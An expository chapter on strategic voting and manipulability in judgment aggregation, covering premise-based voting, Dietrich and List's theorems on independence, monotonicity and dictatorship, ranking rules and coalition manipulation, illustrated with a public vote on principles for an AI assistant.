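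Member 2 has evidence that the candidate is a good teacher and a poor researcher. If she votes no on research and the other two vote according to their evidence, her vote on teaching affects tenure only when the others split on teaching and both vote yes on research. In that case, two of the three pieces of evidence are favorable for teaching, and two of the three for research. One favorable piece cancels the unfavorable one, which leaves a 60% chance that the candidate is good at teaching and a 60% chance for research. The chance of both is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Granting tenure would probably be a mistake, so she should vote no on teaching, although she believes that the candidate teaches well.

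The answer depends on the probability $p$ that the evidence is right. In the decisive case, the candidate deserves tenure with probability $p^2$, which exceeds one half only if $p$ is above about 71%. If $p$ is 80%, the chance is 64%, so she should vote truthfully on teaching.

It also depends on what "right" means. Bozbay distinguishes voters who want the correct decision from voters who want the whole judgment set to be correct. If member 2 wanted the committee to be correct about teaching and research as well as tenure, she would vote yes on teaching. When her vote is decisive, voting yes makes the whole judgment set correct with probability 36%, and voting no does so with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%.

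Voting directly on tenure doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the committee has seven members, whose evidence on each question is right 80% of the time, and that six of them vote for tenure only if their evidence is favorable on both questions. If the seventh has favorable evidence on teaching but unfavorable evidence on research, she gives the candidate a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance of deserving tenure. But her vote matters only if exactly three of the other six vote for tenure. That is more likely if the candidate deserves it, because each of the six votes for tenure with probability 64% if the candidate is good at both, but only 16% if the candidate is good at just one. This raises her estimate to about 54%, so she should vote for tenure.

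In Dietrich and List's model, an outcome-oriented participant never has a reason to lie in a vote on the conclusion. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, point out that truthful voting on the conclusion may not be an equilibrium when people share a goal but have different evidence. A simpler reason they give for voting against one's evidence is that one kind of mistake may be worse than the other. A juror who dreads convicting an innocent person may vote to acquit even if the evidence leans slightly toward guilt.

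The journal version, de Clippel and Eliaz (2015), nevertheless finds that premise-based voting is better at combining what people know, for any finite group. This advantage nearly always becomes negligible in large groups. The 2013 version proves that for every symmetric equilibrium of a vote on the conclusion (one where people with the same evidence vote the same way), premise-based voting has one that leads to the same decisions. When the conclusion requires all the premises, voters can reproduce those decisions by voting yes on every premise if they would have voted for the conclusion, and no on every premise otherwise. The recipe prescribes the same ballots for outcome-oriented participants, so the recorded judgments on the premises can be false even when nobody has a conflicting interest.

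All these models assume there is a fact for the group to find. They suit a premise like b, about whether one-sided political writing does serious harm, better than premise a, on which people may disagree because their values differ.

For questions of fact, an organizer could try to choose a rule under which honest voting makes the best use of everyone's evidence. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, find that in some cases this should be a quota rule, which accepts each proposition if its share of yes votes exceeds that proposition's threshold. According to Bozbay, a suitable rule always exists when the group judges two logically independent issues. If the answer to one issue restricts the answer to the other, no such rule exists for voters who want the whole judgment set to be correct, and one exists only in rare cases for voters who just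 want the right decision. In those cases, the rule accepts both issues only if every voter does.

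## Testing whether a counting rule can be exploited

The organizers of a vote rarely know what the participants want from the result, but they know how they will count the ballots. They can therefore check in advance whether their rule ever gives someone an opportunity to gain by misreporting their views. Dietrich and List reduce this check to two properties of the rule.

### What counts as an opportunity

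Two judgment sets *agree* on a proposition $p$ if both contain it or neither does. An aggregation rule $F$ is manipulable by participant $i$ on proposition $p$ at the profile $(A_1, \dots, A_n)$ if:

- her true judgment set $A_i$ disagrees with $F(A_1, \dots, A_i, \dots, A_n)$ on $p$, and
- she could submit some other judgment set $A_i^*$ such that $A_i$ agrees with $F(A_1, \dots, A_i^*, \dots, A_n)$ on $p$.

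In the tenure committee, for example, members 2 and 3 can manipulate premise-based voting on c at the truthful profile. They would do so by lying about a premise, so the misreport doesn't have to be about $p$ itself. The definition also ignores anything the participant loses on other propositions.

A rule is non-manipulable if no participant can do this on any proposition at any profile. There are too many profiles to check one by one. If each of 1,000 participants can submit any of four judgment sets, there are $4^{1000}$ profiles, a number with 603 digits.

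### Independence and monotonicity

The two properties are much easier to check:

- *Independence*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, whatever those people think about the others.
- *Monotonicity*: if the group accepts a proposition and one more person comes to accept it, the group still accepts it.

Dietrich and List prove (Theorem 1) that if every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets is admissible, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic.

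One half of the proof assumes that the rule satisfies both independence and monotonicity. Suppose the group disagrees with a participant about $p$. If she lies only about other propositions, the same people accept $p$ as before, so by independence the result on $p$ stays the same. If she lies about $p$, she adds her vote to the side she disagrees with, and by monotonicity that side still wins. So she can't change the result on $p$ by lying.

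The other half starts from a non-manipulable rule and shows that it must have both properties.

1. *Monotonicity.* Suppose extra support could backfire: the group accepts $p$, someone who rejects $p$ switches to accepting it, and the group then rejects $p$. If her first ballot was sincere, she has just brought the group into line with her view by lying. A non-manipulable rule doesn't allow this.
2. *Independence.* Take two profiles in which exactly the same people accept $p$. Turn the first into the second by replacing one ballot at a time. Suppose the group's judgment on $p$ changes when participant $i$'s ballot changes from $A_i$ to $A_i^*$. Both ballots give the same answer on $p$, but the results before and after are opposite, so exactly one of them matches that answer. If the later result matches, a participant who truly holds $A_i$ gains by submitting $A_i^*$. If the earlier one matches,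 a participant who truly holds $A_i^*$ gains by submitting $A_i$. Either way, the rule is manipulable. So under a non-manipulable rule no replacement changes the judgment on $p$, and the two profiles lead to the same result on it.

The second step requires every profile to be admissible, because the replacements pass through many profiles. If some profiles are inadmissible, independence and monotonicity still guarantee non-manipulability, but a rule might be non-manipulable without them.

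The replacement argument can also be used to find an opportunity for manipulation. In the vote on the AI assistant, 340 people accept c both in the truthful profile and in the profile where every opponent of c votes no on everything. Premise-based voting accepts c in the first profile and rejects it in the second. So if the opponents change their ballots one by one, the result on c must flip at some step, when support for one of the premises falls from 501 votes to 500. The person who changes her ballot at that step can manipulate the result.

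Theorem 1 also holds separately for any part of the agenda. For example, premise-based voting passes the test on the premises but fails it on the conclusion. The theorem doesn't require the group's judgments to be complete or consistent, so it also covers rules that sometimes produce contradictory judgments or leave questions open.

### From opportunities to incentives

By Theorem 4, for any part $Y$ of the agenda, a rule is non-manipulable on $Y$ exactly when it is strategy-proof for preferences that respect closeness on $Y$.

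If someone can manipulate the result on a proposition in $Y$, then a participant in her position who cares only about that proposition has a reason to lie, and her preferences respect closeness on $Y$. Conversely, as with reason-oriented participants and the premises, if nobody can manipulate any result in $Y$, then lying never makes a result there match a participant's true judgment when honesty wouldn't have.

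Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that independence and monotonicity are still necessary and sufficient for strategy-proofness if everyone ranks all possible results. Dietrich and List don't require such a ranking.

However, the equivalence covers all closeness-respecting preferences, and the actual participants may have a narrower range of preferences. Premise-based voting fails the test, yet when there is only one conclusion, it is strategy-proof for people who give every proposition equal weight. So a failed test means that someone with closeness-respecting preferences would gain by lying at some profile, but that person may not be among the actual participants. A rule that passes is strategy-proof for everyone with closeness-respecting preferences, but not for people like the oil company owner, who wants the group to reject what she believes.

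### Seven rules compared

An organizer can apply Theorem 1 by checking whether the result on any proposition could change while exactly the same people accept it, and whether extra support for any proposition could turn its acceptance into rejection. If either can happen, the rule is manipulable.

The table shows the results of the test for seven rules, assuming that everyone takes the connection rule as given and votes only on a, b and c. The second column gives each rule's outcome if all 1,000 participants voted truthfully.

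| Rule | Truthful result | Same supporters, different result? | Can extra support hurt? | Manipulable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each proposition | a and b, but not c (inconsistent) | no | no | no |
| Supermajority of 667 on each proposition | a and b, no judgment on c | no | no | no |
| Premise-based voting | a, b and c | yes, on c | no | yes |
| Conclusion-based voting | not c, no judgment on a or b | no | no | no |
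| Plurality over whole judgment sets | a, b and c | yes | no | yes |
| Smallest total distance | a, b and c | yes | no | yes |
| Smallest distance for the worst-off | a, b and c (after a tie) | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the three rules that pass has a different defect. Majority voting can produce contradictory judgments. Conclusion-based voting produces no judgment on the principles. A supermajority rule accepts a proposition or its negation only if enough people support it, so it can leave questions open. According to Dietrich and List, it must require more than $n - n/z$ votes to guarantee consistency, where $z$ is the size of the largest set of propositions that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one member is removed. Here that set is a, b and not-c, so $z = 3$ and the threshold is 667. Both premises pass with 670 votes, while the 660 opponents of c are too few to reject it.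 The group accepts two premises that together imply c but does not accept c.

The other four rules always give complete and consistent results, and all of them are manipulable.

*Plurality* selects the judgment set that appears on the most ballots. In the example, the 340 ballots that accept everything beat the 330 that accept only a and the 330 that accept only b. If 11 of the people who accept only b instead report that they accept only a, that judgment set wins with 341 ballots and the group rejects c. The same 340 people supported c throughout, so the rule isn't independent.

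A *distance-minimizing rule* selects the consistent judgment set with the fewest total disagreements with the ballots. Accepting all three propositions produces 330 disagreements on a, 330 on b and 660 on c, or 1,320 altogether. Accepting a alone produces 330 + 670 + 340 = 1,340. If the same 11 people misreport in the same way, the first total stays at 1,320 but the second falls to 1,318, so the group again rejects c, although the same people support c as before. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List likewise identify plurality over whole judgment sets and distance-based rules as the exceptions to independence among the rules they discuss.

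The last rule in the table protects the person who is worst off by selecting the judgment set whose largest distance from any ballot is smallest. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study it in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* as an alternative to rules that let a large majority cancel out a minority's views. In the example, accepting all three propositions, accepting only a and accepting only b each leave the worst-off person two propositions away from the result. Rejecting everything would leave the supporters of c three away. If ties go to the result that accepts more propositions, and to a before b, the group accepts all three.

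One participant out of the 1,000 can overturn this. Suppose someone whose true view is to accept only a votes no on all three propositions. Accepting all three would then be three propositions away from her ballot, so the rule drops that option. The tie between accepting only a and accepting only b now goes to a, which matches her true view.

With the same tie-breaking, extra support can also hurt a proposition. Suppose some people accept only b and several others reject everything. The group accepts b alone. If one of the others switches to accepting all three propositions, b gains a supporter, but the rule now selects a alone.

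Botan and colleagues prove that no rule that protects the worst-off in this sense is strategy-proof, even if participants only want the result to match their view on as many propositions as possible. Their proof uses six propositions and allows four judgment sets: accepting none of them, the first two, the first three or all six. Suppose one person accepts none and another accepts the first three. The best compromise is to accept the first two. If the second person pretends to accept all six, she seems to be the worst-off under that compromise, so the result moves to the first three, which is what she wanted.

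Such rules offer some protection against lying. Botan and colleagues prove that a participant can't gain by staying away from the vote or by submitting the opposite of her view on every issue. Under a related rule, which makes everyone as equally satisfied as possible, a participant can sometimes gain in either way.

### Milder definitions of manipulation

The definition behind Theorem 1 counts a gain on one proposition as manipulation even if the participant loses on ten others. Dokow and Falik (2018), in *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations*, call this a *partial* manipulation and compare it with two alternatives. In a *Hamming* manipulation, the participant gains agreement on more propositions than she loses it on. In a *full* manipulation, she gains on at least one and loses on none.

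Suppose that a group uses plurality voting, with ties going to accepting everything, and that 340 people accept everything, 340 accept only a and 320 accept only b. A participant who accepts only b can break the tie by reporting that she accepts only a. The group then rejects c, as she does, but it also rejects b, which she accepts, so this is only a partial manipulation.

If one of the 320 instead rejects all three propositions, she can use the same false ballot. The truthful result differs from her views on all three, while the new one matches them on b and c. This is a full manipulation, and her only reason to stay honest seems to be a dislike of lying.

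Dokow and Falik prove that full manipulation is impossible under the distance-minimizing rule, whatever the agenda, provided that a fixed order of results breaks ties. Suppose a participant's lie changed the result from $R$ to $S$, and $S$ agreed with her true views wherever $R$ and $S$ differ. Her true ballot would already match $S$ on each of those propositions, so no false ballot could help $S$ more against $R$. Since $S$ beats $R$ when she lies, it would also beat $R$ when she tells the truth, so $R$ could not have been the original result.

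Two rules that fail the strict test can differ a lot in how badly they fail. Under the distance-minimizing rule, a participant who lies always gives up something she agreed with. That matters little if she cares only about c, but it may deter her if she also values the principles.

### Why a complete and consistent rule needs a dictator

Every complete and consistent counting rule in the table is manipulable. When people also vote on the connection rule, only one kind of counting rule can't be manipulated. Dietrich and List's Theorem 2 concerns agendas whose propositions are all linked by chains of entailment.

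A proposition $p$ *conditionally entails* $q$ if $p$ implies $q$ with the help of other propositions on the agenda that are consistent with $p$ and with not-$q$. For example, a conditionally entails c, because a, b and the connection rule together imply c. Proposition a also conditionally entails not-c, because someone who accepts a and b but rejects the connection rule has to reject c. If a, b and c were all true, the connection rule would be true too.

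An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of such steps leads from every proposition to every other, excluding propositions that are necessarily true or necessarily false. Dietrich and List show that the agenda in the example is path-connected, as is any agenda with premises, a conclusion and a connection rule that requires all of the premises or at least one of them.

On a path-connected agenda for which every profile is admissible, Theorem 2 states that the only rules with the following three properties are dictatorships, where the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed participant:

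- *Complete and consistent results* at every profile.
- *Responsiveness*: for each proposition, the group accepts it at some profile and doesn't accept it at another.
- *Non-manipulability*.

This result is the counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on elections. The proof uses *winning coalitions*, which are groups of people whose support is enough for a proposition to be accepted when everyone else rejects it.

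1. By Theorem 1, the rule is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the result on each proposition depends only on who accepts it, so each proposition has a definite collection of winning coalitions.
2. If everyone accepts a proposition, so does the group. By responsiveness, the group accepts it at some profile, and by monotonicity it goes on accepting it as more people join in.
3. All propositions have the same winning coalitions. Suppose coalition $C$ wins on $p$, and $p$ implies $q$ with the help of some propositions $Y$. Let everyone accept $Y$, let the members of $C$ accept both $p$ and $q$, and let everyone else reject both. The group accepts $Y$ and $p$, so to be consistent it must accept $q$. Only $C$ supports $q$, so $C$ wins on $q$ too. The chains carry this from each proposition to all the others.
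4. For every division of the participants into two camps, exactly one camp is winning. If one camp accepts $p$ and the other accepts not-$p$, the group has to accept exactly one of them. Also, by monotonicity, a winning coalition still wins if people join it.
5. If two coalitions are winning, so is their overlap. Let the members of one accept a, let the members of the other accept b, and let everyone accept the connection rule. The group accepts a, b and the connection rule, so it must accept c. But the only people who accept c are those in both coalitions.
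6. Applying this repeatedly, the overlap of all winning coalitions is itself winning. It can't be empty, because a proposition that nobody accepts doesn't pass. So at least one person belongs to every winning coalition. Whenever the group accepts a proposition, she accepts it, and whenever the group rejects one, it accepts the negation, so she does too. She is the dictator.

Dietrich and List prove the fifth step for all path-connected agendas. The version here works for the example and shows that majority voting fails because the overlap of two majorities, each a winning coalition, can be a minority.

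An organizer cannot remove every opportunity for manipulation by refining the counting procedure without giving up at least one of the other properties. Dietrich and List consider allowing incomplete results and restricting the possible profiles the most promising ways to avoid the problem, though each has a drawback.

### When nobody votes on the connection rule

The organizers might announce the connection rule as part of the question rather than put it to a vote. Theorem 2 then no longer applies, but a replacement is easy to derive for rules that accept a proposition when enough people accept it.

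Suppose the group accepts a if at least $q_a$ of the $n$ participants accept it, and rejects it otherwise. The thresholds $q_b$ and $q_c$ work the same way for b and c. Each threshold is from 1 to $n$. The group's judgments must always fit the rule "c if and only if a and b".

First, let exactly $q_c$ people accept all three propositions while everyone else rejects all three. The group accepts c, so it must also accept a, which has only $q_c$ votes. Therefore

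$$q_a \le q_c.$$

Next, let $q_a$ people accept a and $q_b$ people accept b, with as little overlap as possible. The group accepts both premises, so it must accept c. Only the people in the overlap accept c. There are $q_a + q_b - n$ of them, or none if this number is negative, but c needs at least one vote. Therefore

$$q_c \le q_a + q_b - n.$$

Together, these give $q_a \le q_a + q_b - n$, so $q_b \ge n$. Since a threshold can't exceed the number of participants, $q_b = n$. The same argument with the premises swapped gives $q_a = n$, and $q_c \ge q_a$, so $q_c = n$ too.

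Every participant can therefore veto any proposition. With 1,000 participants and simple majorities on the premises, $q_c$ would have to be at least 501 and at most 2, which is impossible. Requiring 999 votes for each premise would also fail, because $q_c$ would have to be at least 999 and at most 998.

The unanimity rule always gives consistent results, because everyone accepts c exactly when everyone accepts both a and b. The rule is independent, monotonic, responsive and complete, and it treats all participants alike, so it is non-manipulable and has no dictator. But in the example it rejects a and b, each of which has 670 supporters, and it would still reject them if all but one of the participants accepted them.

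Dropping the requirement of equal treatment helps little. *Oligarchies* are rules under which each member of some fixed group has a veto and nobody else's vote matters. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), List and Pettit showed that if the same function decides a, b and c, each from the votes on that proposition alone, then the only functions that always respect the connection rule are oligarchies and functions that ignore the votes. The same work also reports that a function that respects the connection rule in nearly all cases must still be close to an oligarchy.

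If one premise is enough for c, the same reasoning about rejections makes every threshold 1 instead of $n$, so a single supporter can get any proposition accepted. *Consistent judgement aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2008) shows that an independent and monotonic aggregation rule can avoid dictatorship exactly when the conclusion or its negation amounts to a list of conditions that must all hold. A connection rule such as "c if and only if exactly one of a and b holds" doesn't have this form, so it leaves only dictatorship.

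Dietrich and List classify agendas like the one in the example as path-connected, while Terzopoulou and Endriss write that they are not. Each claim is correct for its own model, because the models differ in whether people vote on the connection rule. Dietrich and List include the rule as a proposition that people can reject. Terzopoulou and Endriss define c as "a and b", so nobody can accept both premises and reject c.

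With the connection rule fixed, no chain leads from a rejection to an acceptance, because rejecting everything is always consistent. (Chains do lead from acceptances to rejections, although Terzopoulou and Endriss describe these as the missing ones. For example, accepting a and rejecting c implies rejecting b.) Putting the connection rule on the ballot adds chains from rejections to acceptances. Someone who rejects both a and "c if and only if a and b" has to accept c.

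With this change, the unanimity rule can produce contradictory group judgments. Suppose one of the 1,000 participants comes to accept a and b but reject c, and therefore rejects the connection rule, "c if and only if a and b". The group then rejects all four propositions. This is a contradiction because if a, b and c are all false, both sides of the connection rule are false, which makes the rule true.

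That last step depends on reading "if and only if" as logicians usually do, so that the statement is true whenever both sides are true or both are false. In ordinary language, someone could reject a, b and c and still deny that c depends on a and b. Dietrich and List note that Theorem 2 doesn't apply under this stronger reading, and more rules become possible. For most votes on principles, the stronger reading seems closer to what participants would understand. The case that dictatorship is the only safe rule is therefore weaker than it first appears from the theorem, though giving each of 1,000 people a veto would hardly be practical.

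### When participants give numbers

Some consultations ask for a number rather than a yes or no, such as a principle's importance on a scale from 0 to 100. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List adapt the definition of manipulability to such cases. A participant can manipulate the result on an issue if it differs from her own value and she can move it toward that value by misreporting. This counts even if the result ends up far past her value, so the definition still concerns opportunities to manipulate, not whether she would like the outcome.

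Suppose three people rate a principle at 40, 60 and 80. The average is 60. The person who chose 80 can raise it to about 67 by reporting 100. The median is also 60, but she can't raise it, because any rating above 60 leaves it unchanged and any rating below 60 lowers it.

The paper's Theorem 2 extends one half of the 2007 test. If every profile is admissible, a non-manipulable rule must treat each issue independently, and the group's value must stay the same when a participant adopts it as her own. Averaging fails the second condition. If half the group says 10 and the other half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises when someone switches from 10 to 15. For many-valued judgments, these two conditions aren't quite sufficient. The full list requires that the group's value doesn't change when someone's value moves closer to it, and that when someone who agrees with the group changes her value,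 the group's value doesn't move past her new one. The median satisfies all these conditions.

On a single issue, then, the median is safe from manipulation. With connected issues, it can produce inconsistent results, as it did for the panel estimating GDP, and Theorem 3 shows that the difficulty is general. The theorem applies whenever some combination of values on three or more issues is inconsistent as a whole but consistent if any one value is dropped. In such cases, no non-manipulable rule accepts all profiles, always gives consistent results, treats participants equally and satisfies *pairwise neutrality*. Pairwise neutrality means that when a group is split between two judgment sets, a camp that gets its way would also have got its way if the two camps had swapped views.

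The theorem covers the AI example even when the connection rule is fixed, because accepting a and b while rejecting c is a combination of this kind. It doesn't cover the unanimity rule, which violates pairwise neutrality. If 660 people reject everything and 340 accept everything, the unanimity rule rejects everything, and it still does if the two groups swap views. The 2007 theorem makes weaker assumptions about the rule but requires a densely connected agenda, while the 2026 theorem covers many more agendas but requires the rule to treat competing views evenly. An organizer who wants neither vetoes nor a bias toward rejection will probably find the newer assumptions acceptable, and so can't rule out manipulation by taking the connection rule off the ballot.

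### When participants rank the principles

A company might also ask people to rank principles by priority, to determine which one the model should follow when they conflict. Combining these rankings is a form of judgment aggregation. Each statement "x ranks above y" is a proposition, and the propositions are connected because anyone who ranks x above y and y above z must rank x above z.

Dietrich and List's 2007 theorem already covers rankings, but it requires a rule to be safe from manipulation for all closeness-respecting preferences, including those of someone who cares about a single pair. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, requires this only for participants who want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. The number of pairs on which two rankings disagree is their *Kemeny distance*. The *Kemeny rule*, a standard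 method, selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from the submitted ones.

Even this rule is manipulable. In Lederer's example, five voters rank four options, and one of them has the true order b, c, d, a. If everyone votes honestly, the result is d, a, b, c, which disagrees with her on four of the six pairs. If she swaps b and c on her ballot, the result becomes c, d, a, b, which disagrees with her on only three. She misreports just one pair, and the group then ranks that pair against her true order, but it now agrees with her on two others.

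Lederer proves that no method of combining rankings is strategy-proof in this sense if it meets two mild conditions: it treats all voters alike, and it always ranks x above y when every voter does. This holds for five or more options with any even number of voters, and for four options when the number of voters is a multiple of four, so it applies to a vote by 1,000 people on four or more principles. A computer search established the two smallest cases, Lederer extended them to the larger ones by induction, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified the whole theorem.

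The theorem wouldn't apply with 1,001 participants, and some rules meet all its conditions when there are four options and three or five voters. A second theorem covers rules that follow the majority on every pair of options whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking. No such rule is strategy-proof with four or more options and at least nine voters, apart from groups of 10, 12, 14 or 16, so this theorem does apply to 1,001 participants.

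Whether the Kemeny rule can be exploited depends on the number of options. With three or fewer, it is strategy-proof if it breaks ties suitably. Dokow and Falik find the same boundary for a related method, which takes a majority vote on each pair and then moves to the nearest consistent ranking. It also matters whether a rule treats voters equally. Dokow and Falik describe a rule under which one person decides every proposition except one and a second person decides the last, as long as the result stays consistent. This rule is almost a dictatorship, but nobody can make a net gain by lying under it.

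Equal weights were enough to prevent strategic voting under premise-based voting with a single conclusion. When people rank four or more principles, no rule that meets Lederer's conditions prevents it.

Lederer also measures how much a voter could gain by lying. The *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply the number of pairs of principles that the result orders the way she does. For ten principles, which form 45 pairs, the Kemeny rule's ratio is between 35 and 45. The ratio has no upper limit under rules that award points by position, such as ten for first place and nine for second, because the result may agree with a voter on no pairs when she is honest but on some when she lies.

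The rule that ranks each option by the worst position any voter gives it has the lowest ratio in the comparison, 8 for ten principles. With 1,000 participants, though, nearly every principle would probably be last on somebody's list, so the tie-breaking procedure would decide most of the ranking.

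## How many participants it takes, and whether people do it

A rule counts as manipulable if someone could gain by misreporting at even one profile, however unlikely. How much an organizer should worry also depends on how often a participant or a group can change the result, and on whether people lie when they can.

### The odds for a single voter

Suppose one more person joins the 1,000 participants in the example of the AI assistant. She accepts a, that the assistant should help with lawful and harmless tasks, but rejects b and c. To stop c, she considers voting no on a. With 1,001 voters a premise needs 501 votes, so her vote on a is pivotal only if the other 1,000 split evenly. If each of them accepts a with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of this is

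$$\binom{1000}{500}\, p^{500} (1-p)^{500}.$$

| Probability that each other voter accepts a | Chance that her vote on a is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.025 (1 in 40) |
| 0.55 | 0.00017 (1 in 6,000) |
| 0.60 | 3 in 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 0.67 | 5 in 10<sup>29</sup> |

The last row matches the example, where 67% of the participants accept each premise. Her chance of being pivotal is much higher if she has no idea how popular $a$ is. If she thinks every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then every number of yes votes from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely too, and her chance is 1 in 1,001.

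Her lie stops c only if b would otherwise pass. So if both premises are evenly contested and the votes on them are independent, her lie has about a 1.2% chance of changing the outcome.

Voting no on every premise is still her weakly dominant strategy, because even at these odds it can't hurt her and might help. But weak dominance takes account only of the result of the vote, as if lying cost nothing. Let $q$ be the chance that her lie stops c, $V$ the value to her of stopping it, and $k$ the cost to her of lying. She should lie only if

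$$qV > k.$$

With $q$ at 1.2%, she should lie if stopping c is worth more than about 80 times as much to her as avoiding the discomfort of lying. With $q$ at 5 in 10<sup>29</sup>, even if stopping c were worth a billion dollars to her, the expected gain from lying would be only 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> dollars, which practically any dislike of lying would outweigh. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List note that whether people use an opportunity to manipulate depends partly on whether they care about truthfulness.

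This doesn't guarantee honesty in large votes. Some people may enjoy voting against anything associated with c, which would make $k$ negative, and others may think their vote matters far more than it does. In small groups, members are pivotal more often. On an evenly contested premise, a member of a committee of three is pivotal half of the time, and a judge on a court of nine is pivotal 27% of the time.

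### How many people it takes to block c

A group can manipulate a result that no single person could change. In the original example, b has 670 votes out of 1,000 and fails if it drops to 500, so 170 of the 330 people who accept only b have to vote against it. That is 17% of all participants but 52% of the only camp that can help, since the supporters of c want b to pass and the people who accept only a already vote against it.

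The people who accept only a could instead block c by defeating a, which also takes 170 of them. The two camps can't combine their misreports, though. If 169 people in each camp misreport, both premises still pass with 501 votes and the group accepts c, even though 338 people have misreported and 170 in one camp would have been enough to block it.

More generally, if a premise has $m$ votes in a group of $n$, with $n$ even, it takes $m - n/2$ misreports to defeat it. The number depends on how close the vote is, not on the group's size. If b had 520 supporters instead of 670, 20 liars could block c.

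If exactly 170 people deny b, each of them is pivotal, because any one who returned to the truth would bring b back to 501 votes and so restore c. An outcome-oriented member therefore has a good reason to keep lying. With 180 liars, any one of them could tell the truth without affecting the result. People who dislike lying will want others to do it for them, so the group may shrink toward 170 and then fall below it if anyone miscounts.

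### Groups can exploit rules that are safe from individuals

Majority voting on unconnected propositions is independent and monotonic, so no single voter can manipulate it. Three voters acting together sometimes can. In the following example, 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| | True view | Joint misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 000 |
| Voter 2 | 010 | 000 |
| Voter 3 | 001 | 000 |
| Voter 4 | 111 | 111 |
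| Voter 5 | 111 | 111 |
| Majority | 111 | 000 |

When everyone votes truthfully, each proposition passes by three votes to two, and voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the group on only one of the three propositions. If these voters all vote no on everything, each proposition fails by three votes to two, and each of them agrees with the group on two. Each member of this coalition votes against the one proposition she accepts, and in return the other two members vote against the ones they accept.

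Botan, Novaro and Endriss give this example, with yes and no swapped, in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation* (2016). They assume that participants have Hamming-distance preferences, which give every proposition equal weight. They consider only rules that treat all propositions alike and favor neither yes nor no.

Under these assumptions, a rule is safe against manipulation by pairs exactly when it is independent and monotonic, the same condition as for individuals. Two people can't both gain by lying under such a rule. If they agree on a proposition, a lie about it can only hurt them both. If they disagree, a lie that changes the result loses the liar one match and gains her partner one. For both to gain, each would have to tell fewer of these lies than the other, which is impossible.

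Botan and colleagues point out that this protection depends on voters giving every proposition equal weight. For example, Ann, Ben and Cleo are voting on two unconnected propositions. Ann accepts only the first, Ben accepts only the second, and Cleo accepts both, so both pass by two votes to one. If Ann mainly wants to stop the second and Ben mainly wants to stop the first, they can agree to vote no on both. Both propositions then fail, so Ann and Ben each lose the proposition they support but stop the one they care more about.

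Equal weights don't prevent manipulation by coalitions of three. Botan and colleagues prove that when more than three people vote on at least three unconnected propositions, and every proposition needs the same number of votes to pass, three of the voters can sometimes gain by lying together. The only exceptions are thresholds that accept everything or reject everything. The proof fixes the other votes so that these three voters decide each proposition. In the example, voters 4 and 5 both vote yes on everything, so one more yes is enough for a proposition to pass.

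Three people could rarely do this in a large vote. With 1,000 voters, a coalition like the one in the example needs exactly 500 yes votes from the other 997 people on each of three propositions. If each of those people decides each vote by an independent coin toss, the chance of this is about 16 in a million. But the manipulation also works with larger groups. If each of the five voters is replaced by 200 people with the same views, each proposition has 600 yes votes. All three propositions then fail if 100 people in each of the first three camps vote no on everything. Everyone in those camps benefits from the 300 dishonest votes, including the 300 people who voted honestly.

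### Whether the members of a coalition keep their word

In a coalition like the one of voters 1, 2 and 3, each member gains by being the only one to break the agreement. If voter 1 submits her true view, for example, the first proposition gets three votes and passes while the others still fail, so the result is 100, exactly what she believes. But if voters 1 and 2 both break the agreement, the result is 110, and voter 3, who kept her word, disagrees with the group on every proposition, so a cautious voter 3 wouldn't join.

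Botan and colleagues prove that, under the independent and monotonic rules in their class, whenever a coalition needs every one of its liars, each of them would do better by voting truthfully instead. So these rules are safe from coalitions of any size whose members can't make binding agreements. A secret ballot makes such agreements harder, because nobody can check how the others voted.

The result doesn't protect premise-based voting when people care about the conclusion. Voter 1 gains from defecting because a truthful vote on the first proposition affects only that proposition. But if one of the 170 people who deny b votes truthfully instead, she gets b accepted, as she believes it should be, and also c, which she was trying to stop. Because of the connection rule, members of the coalition have no reason to defect, so they don't need to trust each other.

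### When a group can see that lying pays

The 170 people need to know that b has 670 supporters. How much a group can do without such knowledge is the subject of Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*. The members of a coalition know one another's preferences but not how outsiders will vote. They can only compare the results that remain possible if they tell the truth with those that remain possible if they submit some joint misreport. The misreport is an *obvious group manipulation* if at least one of these conditions holds:

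- Telling the truth leaves open some result that every member considers worse than everything the misreport leaves open.
- The misreport leaves open some result that every member considers better than everything the truth leaves open.

One theorem covers groups that vote separately on two or more items, as in a vote on premises, and whose members may rank the possible combinations of items in any way. Under any rule other than a dictatorship, coalitions of up to a given size have no obvious manipulation if and only if none of them is large enough to force an item in or out.

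With 1,000 voters and simple majorities, a group needs at least 500 members to guarantee that a premise fails, because a premise needs 501 votes to pass. Suppose that 250 people who accept only premise a and 250 who accept only premise b all consider the acceptance of both premises the worst possible result. Both premises could still pass if these 500 people vote truthfully, but neither can if they all vote no on both. They can therefore see without a poll that lying together prevents the result they fear most.

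Blocking c takes 170 people if they know the other votes, and 500 if they want to be certain without knowing them. The example has 660 opponents of c, which is more than enough in either case. Among thresholds that are the same for every premise, simple majority gives the most protection against obvious manipulation. If each premise needed 667 votes, a group of 334 could be certain of defeating one.

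A single voter has no obvious manipulation here, even though voting no on everything is weakly dominant for an outcome-oriented opponent of c. Any combination of premises could still win whichever ballot she casts, so lying wouldn't rule out any bad result.

### Misreports and fake participants

The coalitions discussed so far consist of real participants with one vote each. Someone who wants to change the result could also invent participants. Botan (2019), in *Computational Social Choice*, distinguishes misreporting from *bribery* (paying participants to change their votes) and *control* (adding or removing participants).

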